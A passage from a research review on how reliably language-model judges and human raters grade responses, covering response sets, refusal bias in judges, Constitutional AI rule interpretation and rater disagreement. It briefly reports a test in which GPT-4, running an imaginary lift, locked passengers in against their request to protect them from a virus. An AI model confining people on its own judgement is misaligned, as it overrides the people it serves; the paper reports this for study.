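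Graders then chose the better of two responses. In one version of the test only the graders saw the context, and in another the competing models saw it too. For GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, the shares of wins were as follows, with ties making up the rest:

| Who saw the context | Human graders: GPT-4o | Human graders: Gemini | Model graders: GPT-4o | Model graders: Gemini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
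| Nobody | 40% | 49% | 39% | 53% |
| Graders only | 41% | 51% | 54% | 46% |
| Graders and competing models | 53% | 33% | 68% | 32% |

When only the graders saw the context, the model graders reversed their overall preference between GPT-4o's and Gemini's responses, while the human graders barely changed theirs. The human graders preferred GPT-4o overall only when both models had also seen the context. They were then judging different responses, so the change doesn't show that their earlier verdicts were wrong. It suggests that GPT-4o made better use of the context. The human graders also saw only 100 requests in each version, so Gemini's initial lead among them could be due to chance.

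Across three pairs of models, context raised agreement among model graders by 3 to 11 percentage points and among human graders by 3 to 9 points, though the increase among humans was statistically significant for only one pair. The share of decisions that graders based on style, length and similar features also fell by 5 to 7 points, perhaps because the context gave them something more definite to check.

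Malaviya and colleagues could not ask the people who sent the original requests what they wanted, so the invented details may not fit those people. A benchmark that always described a user with hypertension would favour different responses from one that described a healthy student. But others can read and dispute the invented details, as they can with written guidelines.

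## Language models as graders of answers and of compliance with written rules

When Malaviya and colleagues told graders who was asking a question, the language models among them changed their verdicts much more than the people did. A developer who wants a language model to replace human raters therefore has to check that it grades as they would. For a criterion such as "Is this reply toxic?", the usual check has four steps:

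1. Several people rate each reply in a sample.
2. The developer merges their ratings into one gold label per reply, normally by majority vote.
3. Each candidate judge rates the same replies.
4. The developer picks the judge that matches the gold labels most often, or the one with the highest kappa.

The chosen judge then rates replies that no person has looked at. Its ratings may determine which replies a platform removes, or be used to count how many attacks got a chatbot to write something toxic, so a bad choice of judge distorts those results.

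### Forced choice and response sets

A single rater may see that "You people are unbelievable" could express contempt or thanks, and find both "toxic" and "not toxic" reasonable. Many rating forms accept only one answer anyway, a format known as forced choice. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, study what this does to the choice of a judge. They call all the answers that a rater finds reasonable the rater's response set, and they model the answers on the form as

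O = F(Eθ*)

- θ* is the distribution of response sets. It gives the share of raters who find only "yes" reasonable, only "no", or both.
- E is rater error. It shifts these shares, because some raters slip and act on a response set that isn't their settled one.
- F is how people choose when they have to pick one answer. Someone who finds only "yes" reasonable picks "yes", while someone who finds both reasonable picks "yes" with some probability *f*.
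- O is what the developer sees, the shares of "yes" and "no" answers.

Suppose 40% of raters find only "yes" reasonable, 20% find only "no" reasonable, 40% find both reasonable, and nobody answers by mistake. If *f* is the share of raters who pick "yes" among those who find both reasonable, the overall share of "yes" answers is 0.4 + 0.4*f*. The developer sees 40% "yes" if everyone in that group picks "no", and 80% if they all pick "yes". The majority label changes from "no" to "yes" when *f* passes 0.25, although no rater's opinion of the item has changed.

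Rater errors matter less in this example. If 30% of raters made an error, with half of them choosing each of the other two response sets, the possible range would be 37% to 74%. In simulations with the same error rate, Guerdan and colleagues also found that errors had less effect than forced choice on which judge was selected. Human raters' errors change the target in the same way for every judge, whereas judges also differ in how they choose between reasonable answers.

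The developer can't work backwards from the answers to the response sets either. If people who find both answers reasonable choose between them at random, each of these groups will answer "yes" 60% of the time:

| Only "yes" reasonable | Only "no" reasonable | Both reasonable | Would accept "yes" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 40% | 0% | 60% |
| 40% | 20% | 40% | 80% |
| 20% | 0% | 80% | 100% |

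Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced-choice answers determine the response sets only if the task is fully specified, meaning it includes instructions on what raters should choose when several answers seem reasonable.

A language model's answers also vary when it is asked the same question many times, so the equation applies to judges too. Suppose 80% of people would accept "yes", as in the middle row. Judge A has the same response sets as people but always picks "no" when both answers are reasonable, so it answers "yes" 40% of the time. Judge B never finds both answers reasonable and answers "yes" 60% of the time, as people do. The usual check favours Judge B. But if a platform removes every comment that at least 70% of raters could reasonably call toxic, only Judge A makes the same decision as people.

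### Choosing a judge for toxic comments

Guerdan and colleagues tested the usual check on comments from the Civil Comments collection, using five commercial models of the time as judges. The people who labelled the comments had to choose a single answer, so nobody knows how many of those who chose "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". The researchers tried several values for that share. They then calculated how often each judge's decisions would match people's if a platform removed every comment for which at least half of the raters considered "toxic" a reasonable answer.

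| Assumed share who would also accept "toxic" | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Mistral Small |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 61% | 6% |
| 10% | 66% | 26% |
| 20% | 68% | 52% |
| 30% | 55% | 84% |
| 40% | 42% | 100% |

The usual check always chose Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because the gold labels don't depend on the assumed share. If that share is 20% or less, Sonnet is the best of the five judges. If it is 30%, Sonnet makes the same decision as people for 55% of comments and Mistral Small does for 84%, so the check chose a judge that is about 34% worse.

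Mistral Small's results look odd for a good judge. Raising the assumed share can only turn decisions to keep a comment into decisions to remove it. Mistral Small matched 6% of people's decisions at the lowest assumed share in the table and all of them at the highest. Unless its own ratings changed between the two, it must have rated "toxic" a reasonable label for more than nine comments in ten. It ranks first only under assumptions that would have led people to remove most of the comments as well.

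Guerdan and colleagues recommend a measure that averages the squared differences between how often people and the judge include each answer in their response sets. With an assumed share of 30%, this measure ranked GPT-3.5 Turbo first, which matched 79% of people's decisions, close to the best result. With 0%, it ranked Mistral Small first, which matched only 6%. Changing the measure is evidently not enough if the developer has to guess the response sets.

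In the final version of their paper, which covers 11 rating tasks and nine models, Guerdan and colleagues report that judges chosen with the usual check matched people's response sets up to 31% worse than judges chosen with their own approach. This matters less to a developer who only wants to know which single answer people would give. Guerdan and colleagues prefer response sets because they leave the decision to whoever uses the judge. For example, one platform may want to remove anything with a toxic reading, while another may want to remove only content that has no innocent reading.

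Their advice depends on what a developer can still change:

- If the form isn't final, add a "maybe" option, or "tie" for comparisons, and tell raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable.
- If that isn't possible, let raters tick every answer they find reasonable.
- If the forced-choice ratings already exist, ask for both kinds of rating on a small sample and use it to estimate F for the rest.

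Small samples of this kind would replace the guess in the toxicity experiment with a measurement. The "maybe" option also saves money. In the simulations, judges chosen with one rating per item on a fully specified task were as good as those chosen with three on an underspecified task. But raters have to use the option only for its stated purpose. In Civil Comments, "hard to say" could mean that both answers are reasonable or that the rater had no idea.

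### How a judge treats contested pairs

Many judges compare two replies instead of rating one. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, tested such a judge on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two collections in which several people had compared each pair of replies. They call a pair diverging if raters favoured opposite replies and at least one rater felt more than a slight preference. (Their study of why raters diverge belongs to the next section.) The judge could name a winner or declare a tie, and it named a winner this often:

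| What the human raters had said | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| They agreed on a winner | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Most called it a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| They diverged | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| They diverged, with strong preferences on both sides | 76.0% | 65.0% |

On MultiPref, the judge was as decisive about pairs where people disagreed as about pairs where they agreed. On HelpSteer2, it was somewhat less decisive when people disagreed, except when they strongly preferred opposite responses.

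Zhang and colleagues think that an ideal judge would call two replies a tie when raters diverge on which is better. That is debatable, because a tie usually means that two replies are equally good, and few of the raters thought so. If three of four people prefer one reply, a judge that names it the winner agrees with most of them, but the resulting scores don't show how divided people were.

The judge also consistently favored certain kinds of replies on these pairs, all of which human raters had disagreed about. When one reply complied with a risky request and the other refused, the complying reply won 68% of the time and lost 18%. Between two refusals, one that urged the user to seek professional help beat one that didn't by 77% to 12%, while a flat statement that the model couldn't help lost by 71% to 22%. A developer that has chosen brief refusals for its model will therefore lose points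 to one that made the opposite choice.

The same thing happens when a request leaves something out. Zhang and colleagues took underspecified requests from the CocoNot dataset and had a judge score replies out of ten. Replies that covered several interpretations averaged 8.48, while those that asked for clarification averaged 6.94. Some of that gap could be justified, since the replies may have differed in other ways and an answer can save the user a turn. But the gap is hard to reconcile with the 2023 study of clarifying questions, in which people more often preferred such a question to a list of all the answers.

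Zhang and colleagues examined how much this matters on WildBench, a benchmark that uses requests from real conversations and has a language model score the replies. They had trained a reward model to predict the distribution of raters' scores for a reply (a later section covers its accuracy). They ran it on replies from the five top-scoring models and called a request divisive if the reward model often gave substantial probability to both the lowest and the highest score. They then read the 50 most divisive requests, about 5% of the benchmark.

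In 21 of the 50 requests, one reply complied and the other refused, and WildBench's judge favoured the complying reply every time. Another eight requests were underspecified. In six of those, one of the models asked for clarification, and it lost in five. Six cases are too few to support a strong conclusion, since a judge choosing at random would rule against the clarifying model in at least five of the six 11% of the time.

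Zhang and colleagues propose that general benchmarks with LLM judges include only requests on which people largely agree. They suggest using reward models like theirs to find the requests to remove. Benchmarks would then not penalise a model for a defensible policy on when to refuse or ask questions. But they would also lose requests that could test whether a model asks for clarification when it should, as with the ambiguous exam questions that Vendrow and colleagues deleted.

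### Applying a written principle

Judges also decide whether a reply follows a written rule, and developers use their verdicts to train other models. The best-known method is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, describe how it works. People first write a list of principles, the constitution. The training then has two phases:

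1. A model criticises a reply in the light of a randomly chosen principle and rewrites the reply to meet the criticism. After several rounds with different principles, developers train the model on the rewritten replies.
2. The trained model writes pairs of replies. A judge picks the reply in each pair that better follows a randomly chosen principle, and these choices supply the rewards for reinforcement learning.

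The judge's choices in the second phase, known as AI feedback, replace the human comparisons used in other methods. The principle alone seldom determines these choices. For example, He et al. note that "harm" in the principle "minimize harm" may mean only physical harm or may include emotional and reputational harm.

Suppose a user wants help writing a scathing but truthful online review of a plumber. One reply writes it, and the other waters it down. If "harm" in the judge's rules means only physical harm, neither reply does any, and the judge has to choose on other grounds. If it includes damage to a reputation, the judge will prefer the watered-down review. A judge that switches between these readings from one pair of replies to the next will sometimes reward frank reviews and sometimes mild ones. If it always takes the broad reading, it will teach the model to water reviews down, even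 though no written rule requires this.

He and colleagues also put GPT-4 in charge of an imaginary lift, under Isaac Asimov's law that a robot may not injure people or let them come to harm. A passenger told the model that the city was under lockdown because of a deadly virus. When a couple who seemed unaware of this asked for the lobby, GPT-4 locked them in to keep them safe. After the researchers told it that some time had passed, it let them out on the grounds that further confinement might do more harm than good. The model's decision changed under the same law because it weighed the harms of infection and confinement differently.

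### Five judges and 56 rules

To measure how far judges differ, He and colleagues adapted 56 rules from the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in 2023. Five openly available models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families judged whether chatbot replies complied with each rule. The replies came from WildChat, a large collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. The researchers drew a test set of 5,000 conversations for the main results and used 1,000 of them to compare all 56 rules.

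Their measure of disagreement is entropy. If P(y) is the share of judges who give verdict y, then

D = −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y)

With yes-or-no verdicts, D is 0 if all five judges agree, 0.72 if they split four to one and 0.97 if they split three to two. An even split would give 1. He and colleagues average D over all the conversations.

For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one of the five judges dissented in more than half of the conversations. Because one dissenter is enough, modest disagreement can produce this result. If each judge independently departed from a shared verdict just 13% of the time, the panel would fail to agree in half of all conversations. For two of the rules, at least one judge dissented in more than 85% of conversations. Under the same assumption, each judge would have to depart from the shared verdict about a third of the time to reach that level. One of these two rules requires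 a reply to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit".

Judges could easily split over that rule when a conversation is about, say, a bug in a spreadsheet, because a reply that fixes the bug indicates no desire of any kind. One judge may pass the reply because nothing in it conflicts with humanity's benefit, while another may fail it because it lacks the indication the rule requires. He and colleagues note that constitutional training doesn't explicitly check whether a rule applies to the case at hand. Some of the disagreement they measured may therefore be more about what to do with an irrelevant rule than about what its words mean.

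He and colleagues also tested whether the judges tended to read rules narrowly, by their text, or broadly, by their purpose. They had the judges apply each rule both ways, took the conversations where the two readings led to opposite verdicts, and checked which one matched the verdict the judge gave without instructions on how to read the rule. On average, all five judges favoured the broad reading, but this depended on the rule. For a rule about minimising existential risks to humanity, the broad reading dominated entirely. For one about avoiding toxicity, racism and sexism, most judges favoured the narrow reading.

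### Prescribing a method or rewriting the rule

Courts face the same problem with statutes, and He and colleagues borrowed two legal remedies. One is to tell judges how to interpret the text. The researchers wrote instructions for 12 methods, consisting of the narrow and broad readings and ten more specific conventions from American law. They gave all five model judges the same method each time and tested this on the five rules that had divided them most.

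Judges who had no prescribed method disagreed the most, or nearly the most, on all five rules. Many of the methods reduced disagreement about a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few did so for the rule about humanity's benefit. The measured improvement slightly overstates the benefit, because He et al. had picked these rules for the disagreement judges showed without a method, so some other condition was likely to look better.

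The other remedy is to rewrite the rule, as a legislature or an agency might. The researchers gave a small language model a rule and three conversations on which the interpreters had disagreed, and the model proposed ten new versions of the rule. They kept the version that caused the least disagreement on a separate set of conversations, and repeated the process until the gains became negligible. In a variant, they trained the rewriting model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it both for agreement among the interpreters and for staying close to the original wording.

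Here the interpreters were not the five different models. They were a single model, Qwen2.5-32B, which judged each conversation 12 times, once under each method. For the five rules on which those verdicts varied most, the best rewrites reduced the average entropy on the 5,000 test conversations almost to zero:

| The original required a reply to | The rewrite requires it to | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
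| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect privacy, reputation and property | Not infringe on them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | Contain nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimise overall threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce them | 0.337 | 0.016 |

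In the first three rows, each rule changed from requiring something to forbidding its opposite. That would explain much of the improvement. Most conversations never involve torture, and a strict reader could complain that a reply about spreadsheets fails to oppose it, but the reply clearly complies with a rule against condoning it.

But the two versions are different rules. If a user describes a cruel punishment with approval, a neutral reply satisfies the rewrite but breaks the original. Seven people compared the old and new wordings. He and colleagues selected rewrites that most of the seven thought did not substantially change the meaning, though they acknowledge that the first rewrite shifts it somewhat. The reward for staying close to the original is a weak safeguard because it counts changed characters, and adding "not" can reverse a rule's meaning while changing very few.

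Another doubt about the last two rows is that entropy falls when the interpreters agree on a verdict, whichever verdict it is. The 12 interpreters may all have decided that a pasta recipe complies with a duty to prioritise actions that reduce global risks, or that it doesn't. The entropy would be 0 either way, but a judge that failed every recipe would be useless for training.

### The same principle in different models

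*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) measures how stable a principle's meaning is when a different model applies it. The method reverses Constitutional AI by starting with people's choices between pairs of replies and having a language model write principles that might explain them. For each principle and pair, a model then decides which reply the principle favours, or that it doesn't apply. The six models included GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek v3.1 and GPT-5.4-mini, and the choices came from three collections of human preferences.

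Different models agreed on whether a principle applied to a pair of replies about 83% of the time. When both said it did, they agreed on which reply it favoured in about 73% of cases, compared with 50% for random guessing. The same model, run again on the same principle and pair, gave the same answer 81% of the time.

Much of the disagreement between models therefore comes from each model's own inconsistency. If all six models depart from their usual verdicts at random and equally often, two models with the same usual verdict will still disagree 19% of the time. The observed disagreement rate of 27% then implies that their usual verdicts differ on only about one comparison in eight. Running each model several times and taking its most common verdict should remove much of the instability, but it can't resolve disagreements where the models apply the principle differently.

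Clifford and colleagues also tried rewriting principles, using examples where a principle had succeeded or failed in predicting people's choices. Agreement on which reply a principle favoured hardly changed, and agreement on whether it applied fell slightly, to 81%, mostly because of the weakest model, GPT-5.4-nano. This is a reason for caution about He and colleagues' method, whose rewrites were tested on only one model. It doesn't refute the method, because Clifford and colleagues chose rewrites for how well they predicted people's choices, not for agreement between interpreters.

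A list of principles also doesn't settle what to do when they conflict. Clifford and colleagues compared two ways of using the same list to choose between a pair of replies. In one, a language model read the whole list and picked a reply. In the other, each principle got one vote and the majority won. The two methods agreed on 73% of pairs. The language model matched people's choices slightly more often (64.5% versus 60.7%), so it presumably added something the list doesn't contain, such as a weighting of the principles. With the rewritten principles, the two methods agreed on 78% of pairs and were almost equally accurate.

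For this reason, Clifford and colleagues want researchers to evaluate a constitution together with the model and procedure that apply it. The same applies to any benchmark whose judge works from written criteria. Replacing the judge with a newer model may change the scores even if the criteria and replies stay the same.

### Agreement on a poor reading

Disagreement between judges at least shows that a rule has more than one reading, but if they all take the same reading, nobody may notice that there were others. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) address this case in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*. They use "ambiguity collapse" to mean that a language model settles on one of a term's several legitimate interpretations, bypassing the discussion through which people would normally work out or contest its meaning.

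In one of their examples, an Iowa school district used ChatGPT in 2023 to screen its library catalogue for books that depict "sex acts", which state law prohibits in school libraries, instead of having people review each book. Librarians, parents and lawyers could argue for a long time over whether the phrase covers a veiled allusion in a classic novel, but the district got an answer for each title without that argument.

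Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that people and institutions routinely settle the meaning of ambiguous terms, but they see three differences with language models. The same model interprets terms for a huge number of users, so any tendency in its interpretations spreads widely. Users often treat its answer as final, where they might treat a colleague's as an opinion. And a court or agency usually gives reasons under its own name and allows appeals, while a model's verdict normally comes with no such procedure.

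Their paper is conceptual and collects examples without measuring how often the harms occur. One harm it lists is monoculture, in which different models all resolve a term the same way. Entropy can't detect this risk, because a panel of such models would have an entropy of zero. The five judges in He and colleagues' study may already show some monoculture, since all of them leaned towards broad readings. If the people who wrote a rule meant it narrowly, making those judges agree more closely could make the training signal worse.

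Consistency still matters because if a judge applies "harm" differently from one pair to the next, the model being trained can't learn a rule from it, and users can't predict what that model will do. When judges consistently apply a poor reading, someone who examines the verdicts may find it and correct the rule, but only if people can tell what the rule was supposed to mean. He and colleagues concede that their rewriting doesn't guarantee agreement with the rulemaker's intent. They point out that legislatures leave debates and drafts that help courts interpret a statute, whereas constitutions for AI systems typically have no such record. A developer could create one by deciding a few dozen difficult cases when it writes a rule, then testing judges against those decisions as well as against each other.

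## Why raters disagree about which response is better

Before developers used language models to supply rewards, they relied on people to compare two responses to a request and say which was better, and many still do. Developers usually merge the raters' choices into one verdict per pair before training a reward model on them. Whether merging makes sense depends on why the raters disagreed.

### Two collections of comparisons

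Zhang and colleagues obtained the individual ratings behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2, whose makers had released only merged labels. In MultiPref, four people compared each of about 10,000 pairs of responses. They chose a winner or a tie, and said whether the winner was slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored each response in about 12,000 pairs for helpfulness, from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues treated a one-point gap between a rater's two scores as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one.

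If a pair counts as diverging when raters chose opposite responses and at least one of them had more than a slight preference, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were diverging. Raters significantly preferred opposite responses in 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2. The slightly higher rate in HelpSteer2 may be due to the difference in format, since its raters were not asked whether a two-point gap felt significant to them.

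Much of this disagreement is missing from the version of HelpSteer2 that most people have used. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes how the researchers and their contractor removed it to get cleaner training data. If the first three raters' helpfulness scores for a response differed by more than two points, two more people rated it, and only the three ratings closest to one another stayed in the data. Scores of 5, 4, 4, 2 and 1 would become 5, 4 and 4. The contractor also removed people who consistently disagreed with others, and the researchers dropped pairs that still had a wide spread. The filtering removed about half of all the ratings, and kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.791. The researchers had also clarified the guidelines along the way, but they acknowledged that some differences between raters reflect individual preferences.

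### Ten causes

To find out why raters diverged, Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each collection and sorted the causes into ten categories.

| Cause | What raters differed over | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Paragraphs, lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified task | Which reading of the request to answer | 20% | 22% |
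| Two refusals | How to decline | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | Whether to refuse on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Errors | How much a response's mistakes matter, if noticed | 14% | 24% |
| Aesthetic taste | Which piece of writing is nicer | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How much the user already knows | 10% | 10% |
| Compliance or refusal | Whether to do as asked | 5% | 4% |
| Capabilities | Whether to say the task can't be done | 4% | 4% |

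One underspecified request was "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is a database program). Both responses pretended to be a server, but one described itself as robust and scalable, while the other displayed a command prompt and asked what to do next. Another pair of responses differed in verbosity. Asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one response used 356 words and the other used 53. Another user typed "Three x 9 minus s3v3n" and asked what it equals. One response said that nobody could evaluate the expression, and the other offered an interpretation.

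The shares add up to about 160% in each collection because a pair can have several causes. Each share is a rough estimate, since with 100 pairs a true share of 20% could easily come out anywhere from 12% to 28%. When three members of the team independently labelled 50 new pairs from each collection, their agreement on the exact set of causes was only moderate (kappas of 0.59 and 0.58). The causes also depend on the prompts. MultiPref includes prompts from a set designed to provoke harmful replies, which probably explains why disagreements over how to refuse are common there and absent from HelpSteer2.

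Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual tastes rather than raters' mistakes. Their table can't fully support this, because it has no category for careless ratings, and the "errors" it lists are mistakes in the responses. The team inferred the causes from the pairs of responses, as the people who wrote e-SNLI's explanations did for other people's labels. Two responses nearly always differ in length or layout, so someone looking for a sensible reason for a split will usually find one, even if one of the raters clicked at random.

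Asking raters for their reasons helps only if the reasons are specific. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) collected a one- or two-sentence explanation with each choice and searched the explanations for keywords. About 17% contained a word such as "helpful", "useful" or "instruction". But a rater who writes that a response is "more helpful" hasn't explained what they mean by helpful.

### Ratings that may not express a preference

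Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers should check whether ratings express preferences at all before deciding what to do with conflicting preferences. They accept that many ratings do, particularly when one response is plainly better, but they are less sure when requests are ambiguous or involve values. They describe three ways a rating can mislead.

One source of disagreement is the non-attitude, an answer from someone who has no opinion. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people who answered the same survey question at different times often gave nearly unrelated answers. People without an opinion may answer to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant, and adding a "don't know" option can produce very different survey results.

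People can also form a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. A treatment with a 90% survival rate attracts more support than one with a 10% mortality rate, although the two rates describe the same outcome. Ratings based on such preferences can still be useful. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that it can be reasonable to train on a weak preference for response A if someone would choose it in 75% of contexts, but they object to training on a choice that depends on wording or on the order of the responses.

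Raters may also disagree because they interpret the criterion differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Suppose a user writes that they have just lost their job. One response explains the rules on unemployment benefits, one offers sympathy and one lists what to do this week. The three raters will each prefer a different response, even though they could agree completely on which is the most informative, the kindest and the most practical. A majority vote would then mostly show which meaning of "helpful" was most common in the group.

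Checking each rater's consistency can't reveal that they are using different definitions. Each of the three raters would repeat their own choice a month later, and would still make it if the request were reworded or the order of the responses were swapped. Raters who share a definition but disagree about the responses would be just as consistent.

Other tests can reveal it. Psychologists speak of measurement invariance when a question measures the same thing in different groups. *Position* (2025), an unrelated paper on giving AI systems tests designed for people, describes the usual approach, which is to model each answer roughly as

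rating = ν + λ × quality + error

Here ν is the baseline and λ (the loading) is how strongly the rating depends on the quality being measured. Researchers estimate both separately for each group. If the quality is informativeness, a group that is only stricter will have a lower ν, while a group that takes "helpful" to mean supportive will have a lower λ, because extra information does little to raise its scores. Tests for differential item functioning similarly check whether people who are otherwise alike respond differently to a particular question.

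*Rating the Raters* (2026) applies a related test to hate speech, with a correction for each combination of rater and survey question. It suggests that language models interpret the more severe questions more literally than people do, but apply the overall label "hate speech" more broadly. Comparing groups can still miss a difference in interpretation if every group contains people with both readings. Interviewing each person about how they understood the criterion avoids this problem, but takes time.

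### Inconsistent ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such problems in two existing collections. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people from 75 countries talk to language models and rate the responses on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Participants couldn't see the score from 1 to 100 that the slider recorded, and they had no guidelines on what makes a response good.

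In 44 cases, the same person gave identical responses from the same model to the same prompt scores at least 15 points apart, with an average gap of 35 points. One person scored "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 as a reply to "Hello". Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. In one case of constructed preferences, a person rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and 54, perhaps seeing it as balanced the first time and evasive the second.

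The method partly determined the classification, because the coders asked whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about such content and decided that nobody could have one about greetings. Another possible explanation for the three scores is that PRISM's participants rated up to four responses to an opening message together, so the same greeting may have looked better or worse depending on the others. Ghafouri and colleagues selected the 44 cases for their inconsistency, so these cases don't show how common non-attitudes are.

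For the second collection, *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate how harmful each of 150 prompts was, from 0 to 100, and deliberately chose many borderline prompts. They regard the disagreement among raters as systematic. For example, people who had experienced more online toxicity gave higher ratings, and more educated people gave lower ones. But raters' traits explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% with combinations of traits included, while features of the prompts explained 27%. Most differences between individuals therefore remain unexplained.

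Nobody in PluriHarms rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared each person's ratings of similar prompts. A single researcher judged three pairs of prompts to be equivalent requests in different words, and a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of these comparisons. The rate was 5% for a pair about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, 22% for one about finding weaknesses in software and 24% for one about defeating a nuclear reactor's safety systems. If carelessness were the only cause, the rates should have been more similar, though ratings of obviously harmless prompts have less room to vary. Raters might also have interpreted the two prompts in a pair differently. One reactor prompt asks for a rapid increase in reactivity and the other for maximum power output, so a rater could take the first as sabotage and the second as reckless engineering.

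According to the summary of Ghafouri and colleagues' paper, removing inconsistent raters changes the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The figure in the appendix is lower. The researchers split the raters at the median of an inconsistency score and simulated majority votes among five people. The verdict changed on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%) when they used only the more consistent half, and on 11 prompts when they used only the less consistent half. Together these make 28 prompts, or 18.7%, so the summary's figure seems to combine the two. The paper doesn't report how many verdicts would change if the raters were split at random, and some verdicts on borderline prompts would.

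The score itself may not measure inconsistency. It takes all of a person's ratings on one theme, such as privacy, and divides their variance by the variance of equally many ratings drawn at random from everything that person rated. A ratio near 1 means that the person's ratings within a theme vary as much as their ratings in general. But the prompts within a theme differ in how harmful they are. Compare two people rating five prompts about privacy:

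| | Ratings | Variance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judges by topic | 80, 85, 85, 90, 90 | 14 |
| Judges by what the prompt asks for | 10, 20, 50, 80, 90 | 1,000 |

If their ratings vary about equally overall, the second person counts as far less consistent, although they may simply have read the prompts more closely. This would also help explain why the "inconsistent" half gave ratings 13.2 points lower on average. Someone who considers any prompt on a sensitive topic harmful will get a low inconsistency score and a high average rating without being more reliable. Ghafouri and colleagues instead take the gap as a sign that inconsistency biases verdicts towards permissiveness.

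### Telling stable disagreement from unstable choices

Zhang and colleagues want to keep the disagreement in the data, and Ghafouri and colleagues want to find out what it consists of first. Most datasets can't settle which approach is right, because people rarely rate the same pair twice. Suppose four fifths of people prefer response A and nobody ever changes their mind. Four raters will then disagree 59% of the time (1 − 0.8⁴ − 0.2⁴). If everyone instead leans towards A but picks B one time in five, four raters will disagree exactly as often. Only a second rating from the same person can separate the two cases. People repeat their choice every time in the first case and 68% of the time in the second (0.8² + 0.2²).

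*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) happens to report the same figure. Ten people judged pairs of responses again after three days and preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. The sample is small, and a move to "about the same" counts as a change. Judgements of "slightly better" were so unstable that the researchers tested their models only on judgements of "much better". By that standard, the 11% and 15% of pairs with strong preferences on both sides are firmer evidence of real disagreement than the 39% and 24%.

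People can be much more consistent in other tasks. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, and no repeated score changed by more than one point, even when the order of the responses was reversed. Similarity may be easier to judge than quality.

Separate ratings for each quality can show whether people differ over what "better" means. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) describes seven people who compared stories overall and on specific qualities. They often disagreed about which story was better overall, but for six of the seven, overall choices matched their own choices on a single quality fairly well (kappas of 0.47 to 0.83). Some put clarity first and others emotional immediacy. A person who likes a story may also rate its individual qualities higher,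 which would inflate the kappas.

Raters' written reasons suggest that some disagreements come from different interpretations of the grading criterion. In *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026), native Arabic speakers rated how culturally appropriate chatbot responses were. Each of the 50 most disputed responses received both the lowest and the highest score. In nearly every case, both raters gave coherent reasons based on different ideas of what "culturally appropriate" means.

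These results support Zhang and colleagues' view that disagreement is rarely just noise, and Ghafouri and colleagues' warning that raters may be measuring different things. As with toxicity labels, how to handle this depends on whether raters were applying a rule or giving their own views. PRISM's participants had no definition to apply, so what each of them counted as good was part of the preference that Kirk and colleagues wanted to record.

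Repeated ratings need not add much work. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each person's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. In MultiPref, where people rated about 225 pairs each, 15 to 20 repeats would be 7–9% of each person's items. In HelpSteer2, where people rated about 75 examples each, they would be 20–27%, so a developer would do better to hire fewer people and have each rate more examples.

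### What filtering removes

Developers often filter out bad raters by checking who disagrees with the others, which can also remove people with minority views. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested three such filters on two collections of ratings in which other checks had already identified the spammers. Spammers made up 15% and 19% of the raters, but the filters did best when they removed fewer than 5%. When they removed more, the average ratings moved away from those of the genuine raters, and the filters often removed dissenters while leaving spammers in. Most spammers' answers looked like everyone else's. Those who stood out tended to give the same answer every time, which will match the majority quite often if it is the most common answer.

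*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) simulated a 20% minority who held different views on some items. As the share of divisive items rose, standard methods of merging labels kept recovering the majority's view but increasingly got the minority's wrong. The paper's own method, which estimates a label for each group, recovered both fairly well and estimated raters' reliability more accurately (a correlation of 0.81 with the true values, against 0.58 for the closest standard method). However, it helps only if people's interpretations align with their groups.

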